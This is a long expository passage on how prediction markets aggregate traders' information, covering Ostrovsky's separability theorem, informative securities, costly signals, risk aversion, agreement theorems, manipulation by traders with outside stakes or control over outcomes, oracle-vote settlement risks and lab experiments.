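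Under conditional independence, each trader reports how strongly their evidence favours each outcome, so the operator can remove one trader's report without knowing the full information structure. In the two-coin example, the operator would need to know how the coins jointly decide the event. Each coin would also add $34.66 of value when the other was already known, so the operator would pay $69.31 in total for information worth $56.23.

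## When the final price holds everything the traders know

A market's final price can be right even when traders delay revealing what they know. In the three-trade game where both coins must land heads, Alice hides her coin until her last trade, but that trade brings the price to 0 or 1. Other markets settle immediately and permanently on a price that contains none of the traders' information.

The standard example of a price that fails to combine the traders' information is the exclusive-or game. Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins, and the event is that the coins differ. Together they know whether it happened, but each alone gives it a probability of 0.50, whatever their coin shows. If the market opens at 0.50, neither can expect to earn anything by moving the price, so an outsider watching the price can't distinguish this market from one whose traders know nothing.

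A trader could put a code in the last digits of a price, but it would help only if the other trader was looking for it. If each trader expects the other to ignore small price changes, the price can stay at 0.50 forever.

Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan describe an election with the same structure in *Designing Informative Securities* (2012). A caucus-goer in Iowa knows whether a candidate will win there, but not what this means for the general election. An analyst in Washington knows whether the national result will match Iowa's, but not who will win Iowa. Each gives the candidate an even chance of winning the general election.

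### Separable securities

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, worked out which securities can get stuck like this. A security is a contract whose payout, X, depends on the state of the world. In the coin games, a state is a pair of results, such as heads for Alice and tails for Bob. A security is non-separable if there are a probability distribution P over the states and a price *v* such that

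- every trader expects X to be worth *v*, whichever signal they hold among those possible under P, and
- X differs from *v* in at least one state that is possible under P.

If no such P and *v* exist, the security is separable. P doesn't have to be the traders' prior, and it may give some states zero probability. The definition covers every distribution because beliefs change during trading, and the market could get stuck at any of them.

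The exclusive-or security is non-separable because, when the four states are equally likely, both traders expect it to be worth 0.50 even though its actual value is 0 or 1.

A security that pays 1 dollar if both coins land heads is separable. If two heads are possible under P, Alice's expected value is above zero when her coin is heads and zero when it is tails. She can expect the same value with every possible signal only if her coin cannot be tails under P. The same is true for Bob, so both coins must be heads and the security's value is certain. If two heads are impossible, the security is certain to be worth nothing.

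Another test, which Ostrovsky adapted from work by Peter DeMarzo and Costis Skiadas, is useful for a security that pays 1 dollar per head. The test assigns each trader a number of points, positive or negative, for each signal. The security is separable if, for every price *v*, the points can be chosen so that the traders' total is positive in every state where the security is worth more than *v* and negative in every state where it is worth less.

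| Security | Price *v* | Points for heads | Points for tails | Total with two heads | Total with one head | Total with no heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.50 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Number of heads | 1.50 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

For the number of heads, we can give 1 − *v*/2 points for each head and −*v*/2 for each tail. The total is then always X − *v*, so the security passes at every price. For the security on both heads, the points in the table work at any price between 0 and 1.

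The exclusive-or security fails at 0.50. The totals would have to be positive in the two states where the coins differ and negative in the two where they match. But each pair of states includes each of the four signals once, so both pairs of totals add up to the same sum, which can't be both positive and negative.

To see why passing the test guarantees separability, suppose that every trader expects X to be worth *v*. Then X − *v* averages zero for each of Alice's signals, so it still averages zero after we multiply it by her points. The same is true for Bob's points, and therefore for the total of their points. But the product of X − *v* and this total is positive wherever X differs from *v*, so it can average zero only if X never differs from *v*.

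Ostrovsky uses the test to identify two broad classes of separable securities. When each trader's signal is a number, a security is separable if it pays the lowest signal, the highest, the median or the signal at any other fixed rank. A security is also separable if its payout depends only on the sum of the signals and never falls as the sum rises. A market on a majority vote belongs to the second class when each trader knows one vote. The exclusive-or security doesn't, because its payout rises from 0 to 1 with the first head and falls back to 0 with the second.

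Separability depends on both the contract and what the traders know. A security on who wins an election is separable if each trader knows one vote, but not if the traders are the analyst and the caucus-goer.

### Ostrovsky's theorem

The theorem concerns a market scoring rule with the following features:

- There are finitely many traders and states. The traders are risk-neutral and share a prior, and their signals can be related in any way.
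- The signals together determine what the security pays.
- The traders take turns in a fixed order, with infinitely many turns packed into a limited time.
- The operator uses any strictly proper scoring rule, with or without a discount on later payoffs. All possible scores are finite, which Ostrovsky ensures for the logarithmic rule by placing its endpoints slightly beyond the security's lowest and highest values.

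If the security is separable, the price converges to the security's true value in every Nash equilibrium, whatever the prior. The chance of the price being wrong by more than any given amount shrinks to zero as trading goes on. If the security is non-separable, there is a prior for which the market has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium where every trader keeps setting the price *v* from the definition, so the price does not fully aggregate the traders' information.

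In an endless market with informative independent signals, no equilibrium reveals everything within a finite number of trades, because each trader holds back information to get the larger share of the profit. The theorem shows that if the security is separable, the price still gets arbitrarily close to the truth in any equilibrium that exists.

Ostrovsky proves the same result for Albert Kyle's 1985 model of a stock market. In this model, uninformed traders buy and sell at random, and market makers set each price to the security's expected value given the total orders. The result therefore doesn't depend on an operator's subsidy, as long as someone else's losses fund the informed traders' profits.

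### Why a wrong price cannot last

The proof for the market scoring rule uses an imaginary observer who knows the traders' strategies and sees every price, but has no signal. The observer's current belief always equals the average of their possible beliefs after the next trade, weighted by how likely each is. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and every bounded martingale converges to a limit.

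Suppose the observer's beliefs settle while the security's value is still uncertain. Because the security is separable, at least one trader's estimate must still depend on their signal. One possible signal puts that estimate above the observer's, and another puts it below. No single price can match both, so the trader can expect to profit from correcting it, and this expected profit doesn't shrink over time.

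For example, suppose the traders in the both-heads market reveal nothing, so the observer still thinks all four states are equally likely. Alice puts the probability of both heads at 0.50 if she has heads and 0 if she has tails. She could earn an average of 21.58 dollars by trading honestly from a price of 0.25, and more from any other price. In the three-trade game, she gave up this amount because waiting for her last trade would earn her 34.66. This game has no last trade, so if the traders plan to keep the price uninformative, she does better to take the 21.58 and stop trading.

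In general, a trader's expected profits over all their turns add up to a finite amount, so the profit they can expect from late turns onwards shrinks towards zero. But if the price stayed uncorrected, some trader could make a fixed profit by correcting it at any of infinitely many turns. At a late enough turn, that trader would earn more by correcting the price than by following the supposed equilibrium strategy, so the strategy cannot be an equilibrium. When later profits are discounted, the proof needs a different calculation but relies on the same missed chance to profit.

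The observer must therefore become certain of the security's true value. If the price didn't move to that value, even someone without a signal could profit by moving it there. This argument doesn't apply to the exclusive-or market, because neither trader earns anything by correcting a price of 0.50.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to every equilibrium but does not prove that one exists. An equilibrium does exist if later payoffs are discounted and traders choose from a finite list of prices. If the prices on that list are close enough together, the market price ends up near the true value. Ostrovsky left open whether an equilibrium exists in scoring-rule markets without discounting.

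The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the price converges, which matters to an operator who has a deadline and wants to know how accurate the price will be after 50 trades. Ostrovsky studied the Kyle model with a fixed number of trading periods. With one informed trader, the closing price gets close to the true value as the number of periods grows. To extend this result to several informed traders, he had to exclude equilibria in which one trader's activity keeps prices vastly further from that trader's own estimate than they would be if that trader were inactive. Such equilibria seem unnatural, but he could not prove that they don't exist.

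It is also unclear how often non-separable securities fail in practice. The exclusive-or example depends on the coins being exactly fair. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Alice values the security at 0.49 when she sees heads and 0.51 when she sees tails. Her honest price then reveals her coin, and Bob can move the price to 0 or 1. Ostrovsky notes that for almost every prior, the price of even a non-separable security reaches its true value in any equilibrium of the scoring-rule market in which traders don't randomize. He doesn't know whether this extends to equilibria in which they do.

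But the incentives in a nearly balanced market are weak. With *b* = 100, Alice earns about 2 cents from her honest trade, and Bob then earns $69.29. Each would much rather trade second, and a fee of a few cents would keep both of them out. An operator should therefore be wary of securities close to the exclusive-or case, even though the theorem's strict counterexamples are rare.

### Choosing what to trade

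When a security is non-separable, the operator can sometimes still get the traders' information into prices by adding another security. In the election example, Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan add a market on who wins Iowa. The caucus-goer can trade there at a profit, and the resulting price tells the analyst who will win the general election. The operator has to pay for news about Iowa, even if only the general election matters. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan also construct two securities that are non-separable individually but separable when traded together.

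A market operator needs prices that are both correct and relevant to the operator's question. A security that always pays 1 dollar always has the right price, but nobody learns anything from it. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan therefore call a set of securities informative about an event if the set is separable and its final prices determine the event's probability.

A complete market is one way to guarantee that the final prices reflect everything the traders know. The usual kind has a separate security for each possible state of the world, which pays 1 dollar if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Only complete markets are informative about every event whatever the traders' information structure. They are usually far too large to run. In a US presidential election, for example, the American states can vote in more than 2⁵⁰ ways, and the usual kind of complete market would need a security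 for each.

Being interested in only one event doesn't reduce the number of securities needed by much. Let *m* be the number of states in which the event happens or the number in which it doesn't, whichever is smaller. A market that is informative about the event under every information structure needs at least *m* − 1 securities. If a candidate wins in about half of the 2⁵⁰ states, the market needs more than 500 trillion securities. Most operators would accept a weaker guarantee, one that doesn't cover every possible way of dividing the evidence among the traders.

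If the operator knows how the evidence is split up, a single security is enough. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan assign a different power of ten to each possible signal, and the security pays the sum for the signals the traders hold. This security is separable because its payoff is a sum, and each total can come from only one combination of signals. Smaller numbers are enough in the exclusive-or game, where a security could pay 1 dollar if Alice's coin is heads, plus 2 dollars if Bob's is. A final price of 1 or 2 would mean the coins differ, and a price of 0 or 3 would mean they match.

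Such a contract would look strange to most traders, and the operator could settle it only if someone could later check what each signal was. Choosing from a list of natural securities may be more practical. But finding the smallest informative set on such a list is NP-hard, even if every security on it pays 1 dollar when some event happens.

### Buying more information

So far, the traders have had all their evidence from the start. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) lets them buy a further signal before each trade. More informative signals cost at least as much as less informative ones.

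In one of their examples, a security pays 0, 1, 2 or 3 dollars, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Alice knows whether the payout is odd or even, and Bob knows whether it is a middle value or an extreme. Both expect a payout of 1.50 dollars whatever their signals are, so honest trading stops at that price.

Now suppose that the payout is 0 and that Alice buys a noisy test. The test is always positive if the payout is 0, and positive half the time otherwise. Alice knows that the payout is 0 or 2, and a positive result raises her probability of 0 from 25% to 40%, so she lowers the price to 1.20. Bob knows that the payout is 0 or 3. If it were 3, Alice would know only that it was odd, the test couldn't help her tell 1 from 3, and she would have left the price at 1.50. Her move therefore shows Bob that the payout is 0, and he moves the price to 0. Alice's weak test was enough to bring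 the information both traders already had into the price. Bob also profits from the test without paying for any of it.

The modified condition for full aggregation requires that traders never get stuck at a belief where buying information isn't worthwhile. A security fails the condition if there is a distribution under which the traders agree on a price while the security's value is uncertain, and no trader's profit from their next trade would cover the cost of a signal. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that securities that satisfy the condition aggregate information in every Nash equilibrium, and that for every other security there is a prior and an equilibrium in which aggregation fails.

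They then sort securities by their payouts alone:

- If a security pays a different amount in every state, it aggregates information once signals are cheap enough, whatever the traders knew to begin with.
- If it pays the same amount in two states, and pays more than this in two others or less than this in two others, it can fail however cheap signals become, as long as they aren't free.
- If it pays one amount in a single state and another amount in all the rest, it aggregates information even without extra signals. The same is true if it pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another and a single amount in between everywhere else.

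The both-heads security and the number of heads on two coins belong to the last class, so they are separable however the traders' information is arranged. The exclusive-or security belongs to the class that can always fail.

Almost-free information can lead the exclusive-or security to the right price at even odds, where knowing the answer is worth 69.31 dollars, but it can fail when the answer is nearly certain. Suppose the two coins are linked so that they differ 99.99% of the time, with either coin equally likely to be the one showing heads. Whatever each trader sees, they put the probability that the coins differ at 0.9999, and knowing the answer would be worth only about 10 cents. For any given cost, there are odds close enough to certainty that nobody will pay it. These failures are fairly harmless, since the price is wrong only in cases the traders already consider very unlikely.

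Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that a market needs traders to buy much less information than a poll that averages their opinions does, so the market is still useful when information is cheap. As the cost of information falls, the poll improves gradually, while the market is guaranteed to aggregate all the traders' information once the cost falls below a threshold well above zero.

### Traders who dislike risk

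Risk-averse traders may stop trading before the price reaches their belief, because a larger position would expose them to too much risk. In *Information Aggregation and Allocative Efficiency in Smooth Markets*, Iyer, Johari and Moallemi (2014) asked whether such traders still reveal what they know. In their model, traders can bet on every outcome of the event, and each can trade infinitely often. The traders' combined signals may still leave the outcome uncertain.

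They prove that an observer who sees every trade eventually learns all the traders' information about the event if three conditions hold:

- The traders' portfolios settle down.
- The market eventually charges the same price per share for a tiny purchase as it pays for a tiny sale.
- The signals are conditionally independent.

The second condition ensures that a trader whose information isn't yet in the price can gain by buying or selling a little more. Even a risk-averse trader will accept a small enough bet on favourable terms. Once portfolios have settled, nobody sees such an opportunity. The LMSR satisfies this condition whenever portfolios settle, but many stock exchanges don't, because they impose a minimum gap between prices. The first condition is harder to judge because it is an assumption about how the traders will behave rather than a derived result.

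The final price may still differ from the probability of the event. Suppose the probability of yes, given the combined evidence, is 70%, and each trader will have twice as much money if the answer is yes as if it is no. If the traders value money logarithmically, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them after a yes. They will trade until the price of yes is (0.70 × ½)/(0.70 × ½ + 0.30), or about 0.54. An observer who read that price as the probability would underestimate it by 16 percentage points. But Iyer and colleagues show that an observer who knows one trader's final portfolio and attitude to risk can recover the 70% from the price. If at least one trader is risk-neutral, the final price is 0.70.

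Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found that the final price of a separable security can fail to reflect everything the traders know when they dislike ambiguity. Under ambiguity, unlike risk, traders can't attach precise probabilities to the outcomes.

Conditional independence matters because settled portfolios show only that no single trader has useful information left. Two traders might still have information that is useful when combined, as in the exclusive-or game. Iyer and colleagues allow one exception, where some traders get their information from others, such as an investor who relies on a broker's research department.

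### Agreement without accuracy

These results grew out of an older question, whether rational people can agree to disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that they can't if they share a prior and their beliefs about an event are common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives the event a probability of 0.70 and Bob gives it 0.40. Alice may have any of several signals consistent with what is common knowledge, but each would lead her to 0.70, so the probability given common knowledge alone must also be 0.70. The same argument with Bob's signals makes that probability 0.40, which is a contradiction.

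Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how beliefs become common knowledge, but John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described one way in 1982. Two people take turns announcing their honest beliefs and updating on what they hear. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the two must agree after finitely many announcements. In the earlier example with a numbered clue, suppose the clue is 3 and Alice announces two thirds. Bob infers that she has learned "3 or 4". He has learned "2 or 3", so he knows that the clue is 3 and announces one half. Alice can work out the clue from his answer, and they agree.

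Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page extended the process in 1986 to people who see only a public summary of what everyone does, which is closer to watching a market price. In 1990 they used a proper scoring rule repeatedly to help forecasters combine their information. Ostrovsky describes this idea as a forerunner of Hanson's market. If traders are honest at every turn, a market scoring rule is the same as the process with announcements. Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan show that such traders are certain to fully aggregate their information within finitely many rounds only if the securities are separable.

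Reaching agreement doesn't take long, even when people know a great deal. Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that the number of messages needed depends on how closely and how reliably people want to agree, not on how much information they hold. Kong and Schoenebeck give a short proof in terms of bits. They define near-agreement as the point where each person's signal would add at most ε bits to what is already public. Until then, each round of honest announcements makes at least ε/2 more bits public. A yes-or-no event has at most one bit of uncertainty, so near-agreement takes at most 2/ε rounds, or 200 rounds when ε = 0.01.

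But the agreed forecast may be a false consensus, as when Alice and Bob both announce 0.50 in the exclusive-or game. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this can't happen when signals are conditionally independent. In that case, if each of *n* people has at most ε bits left to add, all their signals together can add at most *n*ε bits.

For two people, write H for everything announced so far. By the chain rule, what both signals would add is

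I(A,B;E|H) = I(A;E|H) + I(B;E|A,H).

The signals remain conditionally independent after any announcements, so knowing Alice's signal cannot increase the information Bob's signal gives about E. The last term is therefore at most I(B;E|H). Each of the two terms is then at most ε, so their sum is at most 2ε.

This also holds when people announce only rough summaries of their beliefs. For a market, it means that if none of ten traders could expect to earn more than 10 cents from an honest trade, someone who knew all ten signals could expect to earn at most a dollar. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* independently proves a similar result. Its proof is longer and also covers other measures of accuracy, such as squared distance.

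Conditional independence is sufficient but not necessary for such a bound. With two independent coins and a market on whether both land heads, the complementarity coefficient never falls below 0.764, so the coins together are never worth more than about 1.31 times the sum of their separate values. If neither trader can still add more than ε bits alone, the two together can add at most about 2.6ε bits. In the exclusive-or game, the coefficient starts at zero, and two signals that are worthless separately are worth a full bit together.

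## Traders who gain from the price or can change the outcome

So far, Alice and Bob have earned money only from the market. But an operator often wants a forecast to help it make a decision, and the people who know most may care about that decision. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a health agency that uses a market on the coming flu season to decide how many vaccines to buy. A vaccine maker probably has useful information about the flu, but it sells more vaccine if the market's final price is high.

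This causes trouble only because the company's income depends on the price. If the company earned more in a bad flu season regardless of what the market predicted, its trades couldn't change that income, and a risk-neutral company would trade as if it had no stake.

### A stake in the final price

In the model, Alice trades once and then Bob trades once, so neither has any reason to bluff for market profit alone. Alice also receives an outside payment, Q, which depends on the final price and never falls as that price rises. Bob knows this. If Alice moves the price from p₀ to p₁ and Bob then moves it to p₂, her total payoff is

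[S(p₁) − S(p₀)] + Q(p₂),

where S again stands for the score.

In an example with the 70% signals, *b* = 100 dollars and an opening price of 0.50, Alice receives 2 dollars for each percentage point of the final price. Whichever signal Bob has, he sets a price about 34.5 points higher if he believes her signal is high than if he believes it is low. Convincing him that it is high is therefore worth $68.97 to her.

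With a low signal, Alice's honest price is 0.30. Setting 0.70, as if her signal were high, costs her $33.89 in the market, which is less than she gains outside it, so honest trading is not an equilibrium. If her stake were below about 98 cents per point, or if the operator roughly doubled *b*, lying would cost her more than it gained and honest trading would be an equilibrium.

But Bob may still be able to learn her signal. For each signal, there is a highest price Alice would set to make Bob believe her signal is high. At that price, her expected loss in the market equals her gain outside it. In the example, this limit is 0.83 if her signal is low and 0.99 if it is high. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that an equilibrium revealing her signal exists if and only if the limit with a high signal is at least as high as the limit with a low one.

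In the equilibrium of this kind that costs Alice the least, she sets 0.30 with a low signal and 0.83 with a high one, and Bob believes that her signal is high only if the price is at least 0.83. With a high signal her true belief is 0.70, so setting 0.83 loses her $5.22 on average. She accepts this loss because a price of 0.70 would not convince Bob that her signal is high, since she would also be willing to set it with a low signal. Setting 0.83 with a low signal would cost her the full $68.97, so she would gain nothing by pretending that her signal is high.

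The economist Michael Spence described the same logic in the job market. Education can show that a worker is productive, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive workers find it easier to obtain. Similarly, pushing the market price up costs less for a trader who really thinks the event is likely.

Bob corrects the overshoot, so the final price reflects both signals. But the price Alice sets is biased, so an outsider can't treat it as her true estimate, as they could in the three-trade game.

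If the traders' signals are independent, the condition always holds, because convincing Bob that her signal is high is worth the same to Alice whichever signal she has. For other signals, it can fail badly. In one of the paper's examples, with its free parameter set to 0.01, the event is certain if both signals are high and has at most a 2% chance otherwise. Whichever signal Alice has, Bob's is the opposite 98% of the time. With a stake of $1 per point, convincing him is worth $96 to her if her signal is low, since he will then probably move the price to 1, but only $4 if it is high. She would therefore move the price as high as 0.66 with a low signal but only to 0.12 with a high one, so she cannot prove that her signal is high by moving the price.

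### Equilibria that hide her signal

In other equilibria, Alice hides her signal, even when a revealing equilibrium exists. With the 70% signals and the stake of 2 dollars per point, she can set the price to 0.70 whenever her signal is high and 98% of the time when it is low. Bob learns almost nothing from 0.70, and he takes any other price to mean a low signal, which discourages her from setting one. The final price then reflects little besides Bob's own signal.

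| What Alice does | Her average market profit, in dollars | Her average outside payment | Bob's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades honestly (not an equilibrium) | 8.23 | 100 | 6.94 |
| Proves a high signal by setting 0.83 | 5.62 | 100 | 9.55 |
| Proves a high signal by setting 0.99 | −26.25 | 100 | 41.42 |
| Hides her signal by setting 0.70 | −8.43 | 100 | 16.72 |

Alice's outside payment averages 100 dollars in every row because it is proportional to the final price, which averages 0.50 however much Bob can infer. Influencing Bob therefore earns her nothing on average. She would do best if she could commit to trading honestly. Since she can't, she loses money to Bob, either by proving that her signal is high or by disguising a low one.

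The outside payment can also grow faster than the price, for instance if each extra batch of vaccine is cheaper to make. Alice then gets her highest average outside payment in revealing equilibria, because they spread the final prices further apart. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that these equilibria also maximize the two traders' combined payoff in this case.

There is some reason to expect the cheapest revealing equilibrium. Suppose Alice would lose by setting a certain price when her signal is low, whatever Bob concluded from it. Then Bob should not suspect a low signal when he sees that price. If he reasons this way, it rules out every revealing equilibrium except the cheapest. It also rules out the hiding equilibrium in the table, because Alice would gain about 28 dollars by moving the price to just above 0.83 when her signal is high. In other cases, some hiding equilibria pass this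 test.

All of this assumes that Bob knows about Alice's stake. Suppose he knows only that she has one with some probability, and that the stake is large enough to rule out honest trading. Alice sets the price to 0.70 if she has no stake and a high signal, but she would also gain by doing so if she had a stake and a low signal. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that no equilibrium can separate these two cases, so the final price loses information. This is a serious limitation because many traders are anonymous.

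The results also depend on the scoring rule. Under the LMSR, Alice can always find a price costly enough to be convincing, but the quadratic rule limits what she can lose. If her belief is 0.30, moving the price to 1 costs her only 0.98 on the scale where a perfect forecast scores 1. If she would gain more than that by passing off a low signal as high, no price can prove that her signal is high.

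### A stake in another market

Alice's outside incentive may come from a second market. In *Composition of markets with conflicting incentives* (Dimitrov and Sami, 2010), Alice trades in one market, and then Bob and Alice trade, in that order, in a second market on a related event. If the price she sets in the first market reveals what she knows, Bob can use that information in the second market before she does.

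An example adapted from lecture slides on the paper by Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Moller (2010) shows the trade-off. Alice and Bob each see the result of their own fair coin toss. In the first market, traders bet on whether Alice's coin landed heads. In the second, which has *b* = 100, they bet on the exact result of both coins. If Alice reveals her coin in the first market, Bob knows both coins and leaves her nothing to earn in the second. If she leaves the first price at 0.50, she earns nothing there but makes $69.31 later. Revealing her coin earns her *b* ln 2, where *b* is the first market's value, so she earns at least as much by being honest only if that *b* is at least 100.

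Dimitrov and Sami define the limiting ratio as the highest ratio of the second market's stakes to the first's at which trading stays honest. It is 1 in the example, and in some cases trading stays honest at any ratio.

In general, Alice's total is what she earns from her first price, plus the value of both signals in the second market, minus Bob's profit, so she no longer aims only to minimize Bob's profit. If both markets were on the same event with the same *b*, her payoff would be the same as in the three-trade game. Dimitrov and Sami prove that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium gives the traders the same average payoffs. Payoffs are therefore more predictable with linked markets than with a stake in the final price, where those in the table above differ widely.

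### Traders who decide the outcome

Traders can sometimes change the outcome they are betting on. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) mention employees who might slack off at work because of a bet. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies an extreme case in which Alice and Bob control the outcome completely.

Alice and Bob each have a yes-or-no signal and later cast a yes-or-no vote. The vote can stand for any contribution to the outcome, such as the work needed to launch a product on time. A share pays 1 dollar if both vote yes, 50 cents if they disagree and nothing if both vote no. The market opens at 50 cents and Alice trades first. Bob then trades with some known probability. If he doesn't trade, he votes according to his signal. Anyone who trades cares only about market profit.

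Alice's vote is easy to predict. If she raised the price, her bet pays more when the outcome is higher, so she votes yes. If she lowered it, she votes no.

Suppose she has raised the price to *x* and Bob trades next. He knows how she will vote, so he can choose the outcome and set the price to match it. With *b* = 100, he earns 100 ln(1/*x*) dollars if he votes yes and moves the price to 1, or 50 ln(1/(4*x*(1 − *x*))) dollars if he votes no and moves it to 0.50. At *x* = 0.80, he earns $22.31 either way. He earns more by voting with her when *x* is lower, and by voting against her when it is higher.

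If Bob is certain to trade, Alice therefore raises the price to 0.80 and earns $47.00. Bob then moves it to 1 and earns the remaining $22.31, so together they collect the operator's maximum loss of $69.31. Alice could equally lower the price to 0.20 and vote no. The two traders do this without any private agreement, and their votes may be unrelated to their signals.

If Bob probably won't trade, Alice has to consider how he would vote honestly. Chakraborty's (2017) doctoral thesis, *On the Aggregation of Subjective Inputs from Multiple Sources*, gives the full analysis. Alice sets the price to the outcome she expects when Bob's chance of trading is below a cut-off, and to the price that secures his cooperation when it is above. The cut-off depends on the scoring rule and on how sure she is of Bob's signal. The last two columns below follow from Chakraborty's formulas.

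| Scoring rule | Prices that secure Bob's cooperation | Alice's share of the joint profit | Cut-off if Alice is 75% sure of Bob's signal | Cut-off if she has no idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.20 or 0.80 | 68% | 2.2% | 20% |
| Quadratic | 0.25 or 0.75 | 75% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Spherical | 0.27 or 0.73 | 78% | 5.3% | 0.2% |

Under the logarithmic rule, if Alice thinks Bob's signal is yes with probability 75% and he trades 10% of the time, a price of 0.80 leads to an expected outcome of 0.89. This is because he votes yes whenever he trades and usually votes yes when he doesn't. She can't profitably raise the price to 0.89, because he would then vote no if he traded. Staying at 0.80 earns her $31.40 on average, compared with $24.94 at 0.84, the best price above 0.80. That price equals the outcome she would expect if Bob voted no whenever he traded.

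If he trades only 1% of the time, losing his cooperation matters much less. She then earns $30.91 by setting the price at 0.87, the outcome she expects, compared with $29.85 by setting it at 0.80.

The final price is exactly right whenever Bob trades, which could mislead an operator. A check of past forecasts would make the market look excellent, even though the traders had manipulated the outcomes to suit their bets. Below the cut-off, Alice's price is an unbiased forecast and also reveals her signal, as long as her signal changes what she expects Bob's to be. Above the cut-off, her price reveals only which outcome she thinks he favors.

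The cut-offs are low enough that even a small chance of Bob trading can lead to collusion. But two people rarely control an outcome completely, and Chakraborty and Das do not apply the model to large elections, where each voter has little influence. As a remedy for collusion, Chakraborty suggests limiting how much each trader can bet and paying people separately for honest votes, based on how well their votes help predict other people's.

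### Betting on how a market will settle

Votes literally decide some real markets. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Polymarket, a large exchange, settles many of its markets through a service called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. The proposal stands unless someone challenges it, in which case holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and the winning vote determines who gets paid.

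These voters may also hold bets. Once the true outcome is clear, shares in the losing side may cost almost nothing. Someone who buys a million of them at 1 cent each and then swings the vote turns 10,000 dollars into a million. UMA relies partly on the threat that a corrupt vote would reduce the value of its tokens, but Liu and colleagues point out that this penalty isn't tied to the profit from any particular market.

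A March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April had about 7 million dollars in trading volume. It settled as yes, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. A wrong settlement alone does not prove that voters were protecting their bets. More than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues examined arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early, which looks more like carelessness than fraud.

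They propose requiring voters to put up deposits large enough that rigging the vote would cost at least as much as it could earn. After a second review, those who voted wrongly could lose their deposits. In a simulation based on past Polymarket and UMA data, 99% of the markets that met this requirement needed at most about 120 dollars in voter rewards under the baseline assumptions. Kalshi, another large exchange, settles markets itself, which avoids the vote but requires traders to trust the company.

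Other contracts settle on the price of an asset, which a trader may be able to move. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a contract that pays if the asset's price ends above a set level. A manipulator buys the contract, then trades the asset to move its price in the direction that makes the contract pay. The dealer who sells the contract doesn't charge extra for this risk and doesn't lose money from it. Ordinary buyers pay for the manipulation, because they pay the same 50 cents as the manipulator for a contract that is worth less to them.

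### Insiders

In the standard model every trader is an insider, since each has private evidence, and the operator pays a subsidy to obtain it. An employee who knows that a launch will be late and bets accordingly improves the forecast. On this view, insider trading is a problem only when it changes someone's incentives.

The employee may be able to delay the launch, as in the voting model. If the employee can trade again later, they may profit by waiting or bluffing. On an exchange without a subsidy, the employee profits at the expense of other traders, who may leave if they expect to lose. The employer may also object to employees selling its secrets, even if the forecast is good.

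*ForesightFlow* (2026) reports that informed trading is significant on decentralized exchanges, and that insider-trading law fits them awkwardly. Its examples include bets on a US operation in Venezuela and on OpenAI product launches. Enforcement has begun, however. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission announced in April 2026 that a federal court had ordered a default judgment against an insider who traded on a Polymarket contract about Nicolás Maduro. Courts issue default judgments when a defendant doesn't contest the case, so this one probably settles little about how the law applies.

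### Whether outside stakes make prices worse

The evidence on traders who want to move the price is mixed. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe a 2006 laboratory experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, in which half the traders received extra money for higher prices. These traders tried to push prices up, but the others responded by accepting lower prices, and the final prices were no less accurate. Everyone knew there were manipulators, but not who they were. This result seems more hopeful than the theorem on uncertain stakes would suggest. One likely reason is that the traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price and could allow for it. The bonus also depended on prices throughout trading, whereas in the theory it depends only on the final price.

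During the 1999 Berlin state election, a party emailed its members to encourage them to buy contracts on the party, hoping to influence voters. The price moved only temporarily. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), later trades partly undo a manipulation, but some of its effect can last because other traders learn from the distorted price.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market with a very rich trader whose estimate is biased. The market usually corrected the price quickly. The distortion was larger when the rich trader held more of the market's money, and it lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to update their beliefs. The simulated traders follow fixed rules and do not try to work out why someone made a large bet, so the results are weak evidence about strategic traders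 like Bob.

Smart and colleagues also note that much of the evidence for accurate prediction markets comes from exchanges with small betting limits, such as PredictIt, which had a limit of 3,500 dollars per market in 2025. In 2024 Kalshi announced that it could handle individual trades of up to 100 million dollars. That year, a French trader's 45 million dollars in bets on Donald Trump temporarily raised his odds on Polymarket. Trump won, so the bets moved the price in the right direction, and they may have reflected a sincere opinion. But trades this large make it harder to assume that each trader is too small to affect the price.

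Other traders can correct a distorted price only if the market pays out on the true outcome. If they expect a manipulator to control the vote that settles the market, they do better by betting on the false outcome, like the manipulator.

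## What experiments and live markets show

The theory assumes that Alice and Bob know the information structure, work out what each price reveals and expect each other to do the same. An experimenter can meet the first assumption by telling people exactly how their clues relate to the event, but the other two depend on the traders.

### People in small markets

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, ran laboratory markets with a market scoring rule. In some the traders' signals were substitutes, and in others they were complements. Some markets had a fixed sequence of trades, while in others people could trade whenever they liked. The theory predicts three differences between the two kinds of signal:

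| Prediction for complements, compared with substitutes | Fixed sequence | Free timing |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaches the price more slowly | Supported | Not supported |
| People delay their trades more | Supported | Not supported |
| People bluff more | Not supported | Not supported |

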